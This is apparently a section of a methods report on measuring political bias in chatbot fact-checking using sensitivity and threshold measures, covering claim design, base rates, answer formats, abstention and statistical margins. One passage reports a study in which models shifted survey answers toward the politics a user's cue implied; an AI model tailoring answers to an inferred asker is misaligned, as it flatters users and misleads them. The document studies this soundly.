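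Researchers also need a rule for claims rated between true and false, and they should set it before they see any answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test based on the six ratings of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". For a yes/no test, the simplest rule is to drop the claims with middle ratings. But the remaining claims are the clearest, and a strong model may get nearly all of them right whatever its thresholds are. It is probably better to keep the middle-rated claims as a separate set and report results for both sets.

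### Making the two sides comparable

If the false right-leaning claims are subtle and the false left-leaning ones are absurd, a model will have a higher d′ on left-leaning claims for reasons unrelated to politics. A researcher can control difficulty by writing each false claim as a distortion of a true claim with the same lean. If murders fell by 12% in a city with a Democratic mayor, the true claim that they fell by 12% and the false claim that they fell by 40% both lean left. The researcher then writes a matching pair about a city with a Republican mayor, with an error of the same size.

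People from both parties can also rate how plausible each claim sounds. If a panel of other models is used to measure difficulty instead, and those models share a lean, matching claims on their mistakes would remove the lean that the test is meant to detect. That is a real risk, since 17 of the 20 models in the economics study by Lee and colleagues leaned the same way.

Topic and political lean tend to be correlated in claims collected from social media. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied posts that Community Notes had flagged as misleading. Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts about health but 64% of those about the economy. If a researcher took falsehoods from these posts, a larger share of the Republican ones than of the Democratic ones would be about health. A model that was good at medicine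 would then appear to be good at judging claims from the right.

Dates cause a similar problem. Claims that embarrass a sitting president reflect badly on the president's party, so a set drawn from one administration will split old and new claims unevenly between the sides. The newer claims are harder for a model whose training data ended before the events. The set should cover administrations of both parties, and each claim should state the date it refers to, since "unemployment is rising" can be true one year and false the next.

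People also accept headlines more readily when they have seen them before, and a model might accept a claim more readily if it appeared often in its training data. A rough check is to count how many web pages repeat each claim and compare the counts across cells.

The claims should omit the names of speakers, parties and outlets. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which a statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85% agreement with no source attached and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The statement was an opinion, but a speaker's name could shift factual judgments in the same way. Partisan terms such as "death tax" identify the speaker's side almost as clearly as a name, so the claim should say "estate tax" instead.

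The last precaution is to use claims whose verdicts the model can't have read. The test that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes used more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. A model may do well on such claims by remembering the verdict or finding it online. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, avoids this by asking several models a neutral question about a claim it is checking, just before it publishes its article.

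A model without web search can only guess about events after its training, so its d′ on very recent claims will be close to zero. New claims written from older official statistics avoid this problem because the model may well know the facts. They also have the advantage that nobody has published a verdict on their exact wording.

### Unequal base rates

Even carefully matched claims can give misleading results if more of them are true on one side. For example, a model might accept 90% of true claims and 24% of false ones, whatever their political lean. A researcher tests it on 100 left-leaning claims, 70 of them true, and 100 right-leaning claims, 40 of them true.

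| | Left-leaning claims | Right-leaning claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 63 of 70 | 36 of 40 |
| False claims rejected (expected) | 22.8 of 30 | 45.6 of 60 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 82% |
| Share rated false | 30% | 50% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.29 |

The model treats left-leaning and right-leaning claims identically, even though it is more accurate on the left-leaning ones and rates far more of the right-leaning ones false. It is more accurate on the left-leaning claims because it tends to accept claims, and most of those are true. A model that tended to reject claims, accepting 76% of true ones and 10% of false ones, would score 80% on the left-leaning claims and 84% on the right-leaning ones.

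The share of claims that a model rates false is p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − FA), where p is the base rate, the share of claims that are true. This share alone doesn't show whether a difference between left- and right-leaning claims comes from p or from H or FA, so acting on it could do harm. If a developer lowered this model's threshold for rating right-leaning claims true until the model rated 30% of each side's claims false, it would accept about half of false right-leaning claims, compared with 24% of false left-leaning ones.

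Because H and FA are each calculated within one class, d′ and c do not depend on the base rate, provided the model applies the same threshold throughout. Making half the claims on each side true is still best, because it avoids having too few true or false claims on either side. It also means that a model optimized for accuracy would not gain accuracy by using different thresholds for the two sides.

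### Fact-check requests on X

Researchers can't set the base rate when they study how people actually use chatbots. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Grok's users were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse held for Perplexity. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts.

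The "share rated false" row of the table shows that pattern, which unequal base rates could produce without any bias. A Community Notes study by Renault and colleagues provides independent evidence that the base rates differ. Notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, even though Democrats posted more in a random sample of tweets. The researchers point out that even neutral enforcement would penalise Republicans more if Republicans share more falsehoods.

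This makes it plausible that the chatbots' ratings reflect only a real difference in accuracy, but doesn't establish it. Flagged posts are a different sample from the posts people ask chatbots about, and users of both parties were more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts. An account's politics is also only a rough guide to a particular claim's lean. Even if the claims do differ in accuracy, the chatbots could still require more evidence for right-leaning ones.

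One published figure comes close to a false-alarm rate. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* cites a preprint in which Grok and Perplexity judged as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Researchers would need separate figures for left-leaning and right-leaning claims, along with the matching hit rates, to look for a political lean.

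The 188 posts that professionals rated are a start. Wack and Warren report that on those posts, one version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But even if the posts were split evenly among the four cells, each cell would have only 47, many with disputed labels.

### A test built from falsehoods

In August 2026, Fox News reported on a test meant to compare the two sides directly (McDonald and Miller 2026, *Alarming study finds top chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods*). Just Facts, a research and educational institute, gave 100 multiple-choice questions to the paid versions of four chatbots. Its president, James Agresti, describes the method in *Artificial Ignorance*, published in Issues & Insights.

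Just Facts designed each question to elicit a falsehood from the left or from the right. One question is whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation. The answer is no, and Just Facts classes "yes" as a falsehood from the right because President Trump had made that claim. Another is whether inflation-adjusted government funding per college student has risen or fallen since 2000. It has risen, and Just Facts attributes the claim that it has fallen to Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders.

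| Chatbot | Correct on questions targeting right-wing falsehoods | Correct on questions targeting left-wing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Just Facts strengthened the test by writing down its analysis plan in advance, using new accounts so that the chatbots couldn't tailor their answers to a known user, and publishing all the questions and answers. Agresti also reports that only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant, which the Fox headline about "top chatbots" omits.

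The choice of questions is weaker. Just Facts wanted them to be clear and neither too easy nor too hard, but none of its stated rules required the two groups to be equally difficult. The groups don't seem to be the same size either. The percentages and the reported total of 74 wrong answers fit 33 questions about right-wing falsehoods and 67 about left-wing ones. ChatGPT's 94% would then mean two mistakes on the 33 questions about right-wing falsehoods. Grok would have given 9 wrong answers about right-wing falsehoods and 11 about left-wing ones, even though its error rate was higher on the right-wing ones.

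Many of the questions were also already online with their answers, and Grok and Claude both cited Just Facts as a source. Just Facts' judgments about what counts as a falsehood are open to dispute. In a follow-up exchange for future research, Claude answered that the total death rate in the main Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials was higher in the vaccine group than in the placebo group. The rate was 13% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Just Facts counts "about the same" as correct and Claude's answer as a falsehood from the right.

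The main problem is that the design has no separate set of true claims for each side, so it does not measure hit rates. Better questions would not solve this. ChatGPT's error rates of 25% and 6% are roughly its false-alarm rates for left-leaning and right-leaning claims, and two different models fit them equally well. One has a d′ of 2.23 on both sides and a threshold gap of 0.88, and would accept 94% of true left-leaning claims and 75% of true right-leaning ones. The other has no threshold gap and a d′ of 1.35 on the left and 3.11 on the right, and would reverse those two percentages.

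The sensitivity gap is unmeasurable in this design, even if the correct answers are counted as the missing hits. A fact that refutes a left-wing falsehood usually suits the right, so ChatGPT's hit rate would be 94% for left-leaning truths and 75% for right-leaning ones. But every question that isn't a hit for one side would then be a false alarm for the other, which forces the two values of d′ to be equal. For the left, d′ is z(0.94) − z(0.25), and for the right it is z(0.75) − z(0.06). Both are 2.23, and they would be equal for any model. If ChatGPT knew less about the subjects of the left-wing falsehoods, or if those questions were harder, the difference would appear as a threshold gap.

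NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which tested 11 chatbots on 10 provably false claims, likewise yields no hit rates.

### Affirmative and negative wording

Models may also do better when the right answer is "yes". In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked three language models 12,165 factual yes/no questions from Chinese search logs. Excluding "uncertain" answers, every model was more than 77% accurate when the right answer was "yes" and less than 65% accurate when it was "no".

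This could come from a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to assume. But the "yes" and "no" questions were about different things, and the "no" questions may have been harder. Search engines showed an even larger gap, with accuracy above 88% on "yes" questions and between 32% and 45% on "no" questions, perhaps because web pages contain more affirmative statements than negative ones. Rewording the same questions could help separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues leave that to future work.

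A gap between a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" can look like partisanship, whatever its cause. Suppose the correct answer on a test is "yes" whenever the facts favour the left and "no" whenever they favour the right. A model that is 77% accurate on "yes" questions and 65% accurate on "no" questions would seem to have a 12-point bias towards the left. Asking about every fact in both forms fixes this, for instance "Did employment fall?" and "Did employment stay the same or rise?" Each fact then has one "yes" question and one "no" question, and the model scores 71% both on facts that favour the left and on facts that favour the right.

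Negating a claim takes more care than negating a question, because it usually reverses both the claim's truth and its political lean. For example, if a minimum-wage rise did not reduce employment, "it reduced employment" is false and leans right, while "it did not reduce employment" is true and leans left. Balancing affirmative and negated wording within each combination of truth and lean requires equal numbers of four kinds of fact.

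| What happened | Affirmative claim | Negated claim |
|---|---|---|
| An event that helps the left's case | True, leans left | False, leans right |
| No such event, which helps the left's case | False, leans right | True, leans left |
| An event that helps the right's case | True, leans right | False, leans left |
| No such event, which helps the right's case | False, leans left | True, leans right |

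Each of the four cells then contains as many affirmative claims as negated ones, so a general preference for affirmative sentences, or difficulty with the word "not", affects the left-leaning and right-leaning claims alike.

The negations should be plain statements. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier work for adding phrases such as "don't you agree", because it isn't always clear whether a "yes" to such a question means agreement.

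A set of only claims and their negations would have the same flaw as the Just Facts test. A model that always rejects the negation of what it accepts would get the same d′ on both sides, even if it knew more about one side than the other. To measure a sensitivity gap, the set also needs falsehoods that lean the same way as the truths they distort, such as the exaggerated fall in murders. Every cell needs the same share of negatively worded claims.

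## Asking the model and recording its answers

A model asked a plain question about a claim will usually write a paragraph, and researchers can't compute a hit rate directly from paragraphs. In January 2023, DeVerna and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a true headline reporting that a retired New York police officer had been sentenced to ten years for his part in the Capitol riot. ChatGPT answered that this was possible but that it had no information on whether it had happened. Researchers need to decide how to score such answers before they see any results, because the scoring rule can create or hide a political gap.

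### Four answer formats

The simplest format tells the model to answer with one word, "true" or "false". Every answer then falls into one of the four cells, but the researcher can't see whether the model was unsure. The format also fails when a model gives nearly every item the same answer, because a hit rate and a false-alarm rate that are both close to 0% or both close to 100% provide very little information about d′. Laubrock had this problem when he asked models whether a human or an AI had written a text. In 23 of 36 combinations of model version and text collection, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

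A rating scale, say from 1 for "certainly false" to 6 for "certainly true", records how certain the model's answer is. The researcher has to choose the rating at which an answer counts as "true", and a different choice gives a different c. The threshold gap is still meaningful if the researcher uses the same cutoff for both sides. It matters less whether the model picks exactly the right rating. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which GPT-3 agreed with PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the researchers merged the ratings into "true" and "false". On the six-point scale, it matched only 10% of PolitiFact's "True" ratings and 47% of its "Mostly True" ratings.

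Open-text answers are closest to what chatbot users see, but someone must read each one and label its verdict. In the headline study, three of the researchers did this independently and took the majority label. Their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Another language model could label thousands of answers, but it might share the political lean being tested for. It should record only which verdict each answer gives, without seeing the answer key, and people should check a sample from every cell.

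The last format uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. If "true" gets 60% and "false" gets 20%, the log-odds of "true" against "false" are ln(0.60/0.20), or 1.10. This number can differ between claims even when the model's one-word answer is the same for all of them, so Laubrock could measure sensitivity in models that always gave the same answer. He added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer word. He excluded conditions from his statistical comparisons if the two words together had less than 30% of the probability. With political claims, some of the remaining probability may be on the opening words of a refusal.

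Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. Many current models also reason at length before they answer, and the log-odds can miss the effect of that reasoning. Laubrock left the reasoning step empty to make the next word the answer, so his results describe how those models answer without reasoning.

The choice of format can change the result. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight models, sampling 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other details for each. Instructions, language, format and asking for written reasoning before the choice all influenced the scores. The test measures opinions, but these details could plausibly affect factual judgments as much, so a gap that appears in the log-odds should also be checked in open text. Debevc and colleagues also warn that a score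 near the centre can come from random answers instead of moderate ones. Similarly, a model that rejects every claim has a threshold gap of zero only because its answers don't depend on what the claims say.

### Order, repetition and web search

The order of the options can determine the model's answer. In Laubrock's study, the raw version of the OLMo 2 model labelled 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and none of them with the order reversed. Such an effect may cancel out in the threshold gap if it applies equally to left-leaning and right-leaning claims, but it can also push the rates for both so close to 0% or 100% that no difference between them is visible.

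The remedy is to ask about each claim in both orders. Laubrock averaged the two log-odds. With one-word answers, it is better to compute d′ and c separately for each order, then average each measure. If d′ is 2 in both orders but c is −1 in the first and +1 in the second, the model accepts 98% of true claims and 50% of false ones in the first order, and 50% and 2% in the second. Pooling all the answers gives rates of 74% and 26%, which lowers the estimated d′ to 1.28.

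Models also choose their words partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so the same question can get different answers. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel asked six models 500 survey questions and later repeated them three times. In most cases the model picked the same option every time. Repeating questions helps find unstable answers, but it doesn't replace testing more claims. Each question should start a new conversation, because earlier claims and answers could influence later answers.

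Web search must stay either on or off for the whole test, because it changes the evidence behind the answers. In the PolitiFact study, DeVerna and colleagues scored models on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives PolitiFact's six ratings equal weight. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so it could often read the correct rating. Another 36% of its answers cited no web page. If a model searches more often for claims of one political lean than the other, that alone could produce a sensitivity gap.

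The pages that the GPT models cited mostly had high reliability ratings, but they leaned left, judging by who had shared those sites on Twitter. The lean remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. It could reflect a bias in the search system or which outlets report accurately on these claims. Testing the model alone requires turning search off, because a test with search on measures the whole product, including whatever the web contained that day.

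### Answers that are neither "true" nor "false"

The model will sometimes answer "unsure", refuse, or give an unreadable answer. Many researchers drop these answers. Törnberg and Schimmel, for instance, excluded 5% to 7% of answers because they could not extract a choice. Dropping such answers does little harm if they are rare or equally common for both sides.

To see the harm when a model uses "unsure" differently for the two sides, suppose it has a d′ of 2 and a threshold at the midpoint for both. It always gives a definite answer on left-leaning claims, but on right-leaning claims it answers "unsure" whenever the apparent truth is within half a standard deviation of the threshold.

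| Answer | Left-leaning, 100 true | Left-leaning, 100 false | Right-leaning, 100 true | Right-leaning, 100 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 84 | 16 | 69 | 7 |
| "Unsure" | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| "False" | 16 | 84 | 7 | 69 |

For left-leaning claims, d′ is 1.99 and c is 0. The results for right-leaning claims depend on how the researcher handles the 48 unsure answers.

| Treatment of "unsure" | d′, right | c, right | Sensitivity gap | Threshold gap |
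|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2.66 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Counted as "false" | 1.97 | +0.49 | 0.02 | +0.49 |
| Counted as "true" | 1.97 | −0.49 | 0.02 | −0.49 |

Dropping the unsure answers removes the hardest right-leaning claims, so the model seems better at judging the right's claims than the left's. Counting the unsure answers as "false" makes the model look biased against the right, and counting them as "true" makes it look biased in the right's favour.

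The solution is to keep "unsure" as a third outcome and report two thresholds of apparent truth. The model answers "true" above the upper threshold, "false" below the lower one, and "unsure" in between. The thresholds are +0.49 and −0.49 for right-leaning claims, and both are 0 for left-leaning claims. The model is therefore more cautious about calling right-leaning claims either true or false. This difference is worth reporting, but it doesn't favour either side.

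Dropping unsure answers can also hide part of a real gap. Suppose instead that the model is unsure about right-leaning claims only when they are just above the midpoint, where it would have accepted a left-leaning claim. It accepts 69 of 100 true right-leaning claims and 7 of 100 false ones, and is unsure about 15 true and 9 false ones. Right-leaning claims therefore need 0.49 more apparent truth than left-leaning ones before the model accepts them. Dropping the unsure answers shrinks this threshold gap to 0.27 and creates a spurious sensitivity gap of −0.32.

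All this assumes that "unsure" lies between "true" and "false". A refusal to discuss politics may have nothing to do with how true a claim seems to the model, so researchers should count refusals separately and report the number in each cell.

### ChatGPT and the 40 headlines

The headline study is an early case of very unequal abstention. For each headline, DeVerna and colleagues told ChatGPT, then running on a version of GPT-3.5, that they had seen something making the same claim, and asked whether it was likely to be true. In 2024 they retested GPT-3.5 on the same headlines through the API, using the original question and two versions that forced a choice.

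| How they asked | 20 true headlines: true / unsure / false | 20 false headlines: true / unsure / false |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, website, 2023 | 3 / 13 / 4 | 0 / 2 / 18 |
| Open question, programmers' interface, 2024 | 1 / 19 / 0 | 0 / 12 / 8 |
| "True" or "false" only, 2024 | 7 / 0 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 18 |
| "True" or "false" with reasons, 2024 | 8 / 0 / 12 | 2 / 0 / 18 |

Excluding "unsure" answers, ChatGPT was right about 21 of 25 headlines (84%) in 2023 and all nine in 2024, though that is a small sample. When the model could not answer "unsure", it called most of the true headlines false (d′ = 0.90, c = 0.83), which shows that a bias toward "false" lay behind much of its uncertainty.

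For the 2023 answers alone, the treatment of unsure answers greatly affects the results. Dropping them gives a d′ of 1.78 and a c of 1.05. Counting them as "false" gives a d′ of 1.01 and a c of 1.47. Both calculations use a common correction, adding half an answer to each count, because a false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z-score.

DeVerna and colleagues also published the political lean of every headline. Of the ten true pro-Democratic headlines, ChatGPT judged three true and two false, and was unsure about five. Of the ten true pro-Republican headlines, it judged none true and two false, and was unsure about eight. The difference of three headlines in ten could easily be chance, although it looks like a higher bar for pro-Republican headlines. The true headlines all dated from August and September 2022, and ChatGPT's answers repeatedly mentioned a knowledge cutoff in 2021, so most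 of the uncertainty probably came from the dates.

An unsure verdict can still mislead readers. In the experiment's belief condition, compared with people who saw no fact-checks, those who saw ChatGPT's were 9 percentage points more likely to believe the false headlines it rated unsure and 13 points less likely to believe the true headlines it labeled false.

The PolitiFact study gave 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 a "Not Enough Information" option so that they could abstain instead of guessing. DeVerna and colleagues left that label out of their main scores because PolitiFact has no matching rating. They also caution that most of the claims they used were older than the test, so the models may do worse on breaking news. These models are now dated, so any new test needs to measure abstention again.

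### Who seems to be asking

A prompt can also suggest who is asking, and a model may adjust its answers to suit that person. Törnberg and Schimmel measured this in April 2026 by adding one sentence before each survey question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another version replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat." The 500 questions were those on which Democrats and Republicans had differed most in surveys by the Pew Research Center.

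Without a conservative or progressive cue, the six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. The conservative cue lowered this to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model, and the progressive cue raised it to between 85% and 93%. On the researchers' measure of distance from each party's answers, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

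The models may have moved less to the left because they had less room to. Törnberg and Schimmel support this explanation with a correlation of +0.80 between how far left a model started and how far right it moved. They argue that a model with firm left-wing views would resist a conservative cue, so the models that seemed most committed should have moved least. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only six models, a standard 95% interval runs from about zero to +0.98. The shift is also measured from the starting point, so if every model ended up in roughly the same place, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest right.

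Törnberg and Schimmel also examined the prompt without a cue. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the option Democrats prefer 75% of the time. When they asked who the asker probably was, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI barely changed the models' answers to the survey questions. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, but these results suggest that leaving out the asker's identity doesn't make a prompt neutral.

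The survey questions were about opinions, so the study doesn't show that factual judgments shift in the same way. If they do, a test with a single prompt measures the threshold gap for only one apparent asker. A model with a gap of 0.4 under a plain prompt might have no gap, or a negative one, when a Republican asks. Researchers should run every claim with no cue, a conservative cue and a progressive cue, and report the gap for each.

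### Checking that the method fits

Separating d′ from c is useful only if the two vary independently. A researcher can test this by changing something that carries no information about any particular claim, such as the order of the options or a sentence stating what share of the claims are true. This should change c but not d′. For example, a model that accepts 90% of true claims and 24% of false ones might accept 76% and 10% after reading that few of the claims are true, and its d′ would be 1.99 both times. If it accepted 76% and 24% instead, d′ would fall to 1.41, and the method would not be separating the two properly.

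Laubrock ran this check in November 2026 with six fairly small open models, each in a raw version and a version post-trained to be an assistant. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI. He told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, and he swapped the order of the options.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d′ |
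|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the options swapped | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Sentence stating a 50% share added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Raising the stated share moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so c could not change. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but in 28 of the 72 comparisons they were too large to attribute to chance. The theory therefore fits these judgments approximately. A sensitivity gap of 0.15 from a single prompt would be no larger than the change from swapping two words.

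Laubrock's version of the check is also easier to pass than one that uses only yes/no answers. He calculated d′ from how the log-odds ranked the texts. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change that ranking, but it can change a d′ calculated from yes/no answers if the two bell curves differ in width.

Post-training lowered d′ for recognising AI texts by 0.34 on average (interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Several d′ values were below zero, so the models rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, a result that moving a threshold cannot produce. Post-training also changed how strongly the models reacted to the stated share. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by 2.77 when the share rises from 20% to 80%. The raw models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount.

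Post-training greatly improved discrimination on negated statements in some models, raising d′ from 0.80 to 3.10 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value possible on the test, in Apertus. In most models, it made little difference on plain statements about assorted facts, the closest of Laubrock's materials to political claims. Since post-training can raise d′ on one task and lower it on another, researchers need to run the check on the version of the model that people use. They should also run it separately for left-leaning and right-leaning claims, because a prompt that moves c for only one side would change the threshold gap.

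## Computing sensitivity and threshold, and their margins of error

The claims in a test are a sample of the possible claims, and a different sample would give somewhat different values of d′ and c. Any reported gap therefore needs a margin of error. In the same test, the margin for a threshold gap is always half the margin for a sensitivity gap, so a researcher can easily conclude by accident that a model is biased but equally able on both sides.

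### From four counts to two intervals

Model A, the hypothetical model with a threshold gap of 0.58 and no sensitivity gap, judged 100 claims in each of the four cells. The margins of error on those gaps depend on the uncertainty in each cell's acceptance rate. If a model's answers to different claims are independent, an acceptance rate p measured on n claims has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Model A accepted 90 of the 100 true left-leaning claims, so the standard error of that rate, the square root of its variance, is 3 percentage points.

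The function z then stretches the scale, and it stretches the ends more than the middle. One percentage point moves z by about 0.025 near 50% and by about 0.057 near 90%. The amount of stretch is 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Squaring it gives the approximate variance of a z-score:

variance of z(p) ≈ p(1 − p) / (n φ(z)²)

| Model A's claims | Share accepted | z | φ(z) | Variance of z |
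|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, true | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.175 | 0.029 |
| Left-leaning, false | 0.24 | −0.71 | 0.311 | 0.019 |
| Right-leaning, true | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.311 | 0.019 |
| Right-leaning, false | 0.10 | −1.28 | 0.175 | 0.029 |

The sensitivity gap adds and subtracts all four z-scores. The variances of independent quantities add up whichever sign they carry, so the gap's variance is 0.096 and its standard error is 0.31. The threshold gap combines the same four z-scores with different signs and then halves the result, so its standard error is 0.155. Multiplying each by 1.96 gives 95% intervals:

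- threshold gap: 0.58 ± 0.30, or 0.27 to 0.88
- sensitivity gap: 0 ± 0.61, or −0.61 to 0.61

Model A clearly has a threshold gap, but it may not be equally good at judging both sides. Although its estimated sensitivity gap is exactly zero, the data are also consistent with a gap of 0.6. For a model with no response bias, a gap of that size could mean 87% accuracy on one side and 80% on the other.

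The variance formula is an approximation from 1967. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d′*, checked it against an exact method, which lists every possible count of hits and false alarms and its probability. The usual 95% interval was quite accurate for a d′ up to 2.5 with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind, so it is good enough for Model A. For smaller tests or a higher d′, the exact method is safer. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices of the signal detection theory*, simulated tests with 20 to 80 trials of each kind and found that the approximation severely overestimated the variance in some realistic conditions. They recommend Miller's method for both d′ and c.

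### Why small tests find bias and miss differences in ability

A sensitivity gap is measured less precisely than a threshold gap because it affects the answers less. A threshold gap of 0.3 separates the two sides' hit rates by 0.3 on the z scale, and their false-alarm rates by the same amount. A sensitivity gap of 0.3 separates each pair of rates by only 0.15, because d′ is the difference between two z-scores and each contributes half of the gap. A researcher therefore needs four times as many claims to detect a sensitivity gap as to detect a threshold gap of the same size.

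The next table shows the consequences for a model that accepts about 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones. The last two columns give statistical power, the chance of a statistically significant result when the true gap is 0.3.

| Claims per cell | 95% margin, threshold gap | 95% margin, sensitivity gap | Power, threshold gap | Power, sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±0.76 | ±1.53 | 12% | 7% |
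| 50 | ±0.42 | ±0.84 | 29% | 11% |
| 100 | ±0.30 | ±0.59 | 51% | 17% |
| 200 | ±0.21 | ±0.42 | 80% | 29% |
| 800 | ±0.10 | ±0.21 | over 99% | 80% |

Detecting a threshold gap of 0.3 with the usual 80% power takes about 200 claims per cell, or 800 in total. Detecting a sensitivity gap of the same size takes about 800 per cell, or 3,200 in total.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity gap and a threshold gap, each of 0.3, and a researcher tests it with 200 claims per cell. There is a 57% chance that only the threshold gap will be significant, and a 6% chance that only the sensitivity gap will be. The researcher is almost ten times as likely to report "bias, no difference in ability" as the reverse, even though the two gaps are the same size.

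This doesn't account for the results for human partisans. In the first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, the effect of congruence on c had an F of 382. F grows with the square of the effect divided by its standard error, so an equally large effect on d′, whose standard error is about twice as large, should still have produced an F of very roughly 95. The actual value was below 1. Tests of a single language model, with one judge and perhaps a few dozen claims per cell, have no such margin for detecting an effect on d′.

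To conclude that a model is equally able on both sides, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing any answers, the researcher decides how large a sensitivity gap would matter. One reasonable choice is 0.3, which for an unbiased model with a d′ near 2 is the difference between about 86% and 82% accuracy. The researcher then computes a 90% interval for the gap, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and declares the two sides equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

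Model A fails this test because its 90% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.51. If the model were equally able on both sides, the test would need about 900 claims per cell for it to have an 80% chance of passing. Accepting gaps of up to 0.6 would reduce the number to about 230, but a gap of 0.6 is too large to count as equality.

Published summaries often skip this step. Sultan and colleagues wrote that ideological congruency "had no effect on discrimination ability", but their estimate of 0.10 fits an effect of 0.15 better than an effect of zero.

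### Rates of 0% and 100%

When a model accepts every true claim or rejects every false one, the z-score of that rate is infinite and d′ cannot be computed. Researchers use two main corrections. One replaces a count of 0 with ½ and a full count of n with n − ½, and leaves all other counts unchanged. The other, the log-linear rule used earlier for ChatGPT's 40 headlines, adds ½ to every count and 1 to every total, even when no rate is 0 or 1. This lowers Model A's d′ only from 1.99 to 1.96.

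*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d′* (Hautus, 1995) compared the rules by simulating thousands of experiments with a known d′. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while replacing only the extreme counts could err in either direction. Both rules did worst with extreme thresholds. When a simulated judge with a d′ of 1 accepted 95% of the false items in experiments of 100 trials, replacing only the extreme counts gave an average estimate of 0.56.

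Suero and colleagues nevertheless replaced only extreme counts, partly because a critic had called the thresholds in Hautus's simulations unrealistic. Those thresholds may be unrealistic for people, but several of the models Laubrock tested gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, so the log-linear rule is probably the better choice for language models. Researchers should apply it to every cell and publish the raw counts so that readers can try the other rule.

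Any such correction also caps d′ at a value that depends on the number of claims. A model that makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 3.7 with 15 claims per cell and about 5.2 with 100, under either rule. If a researcher used 15 claims per cell for the right and 100 for the left, a perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity gap of 1.5 solely because of the difference in test size.

Unequal numbers of items also distort comparisons of d′ below the ceiling. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which half the participants judged 20 items of each kind and the other half judged 80. All had a true d′ of 2.56, but the group with fewer items scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d′*, also found that the number of trials, the difficulty of the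 task and the corrections themselves can distort d′.

The ceiling matters most for strong models, because it hides real differences between the two sides. Miller's tables give the average d′ estimate for an unbiased judge when the researcher replaces only extreme counts. The last column below shows the difference between these averages for a hypothetical judge with a true d′ of 5 on one side and 4 on the other.

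| Claims per cell | Average estimate, true d′ = 4 | Average estimate, true d′ = 5 | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 3.88 | 4.19 | 0.31 |
| 128 | 4.12 | 4.94 | 0.81 |
| 1,024 | 4.02 | 5.06 | 1.04 |

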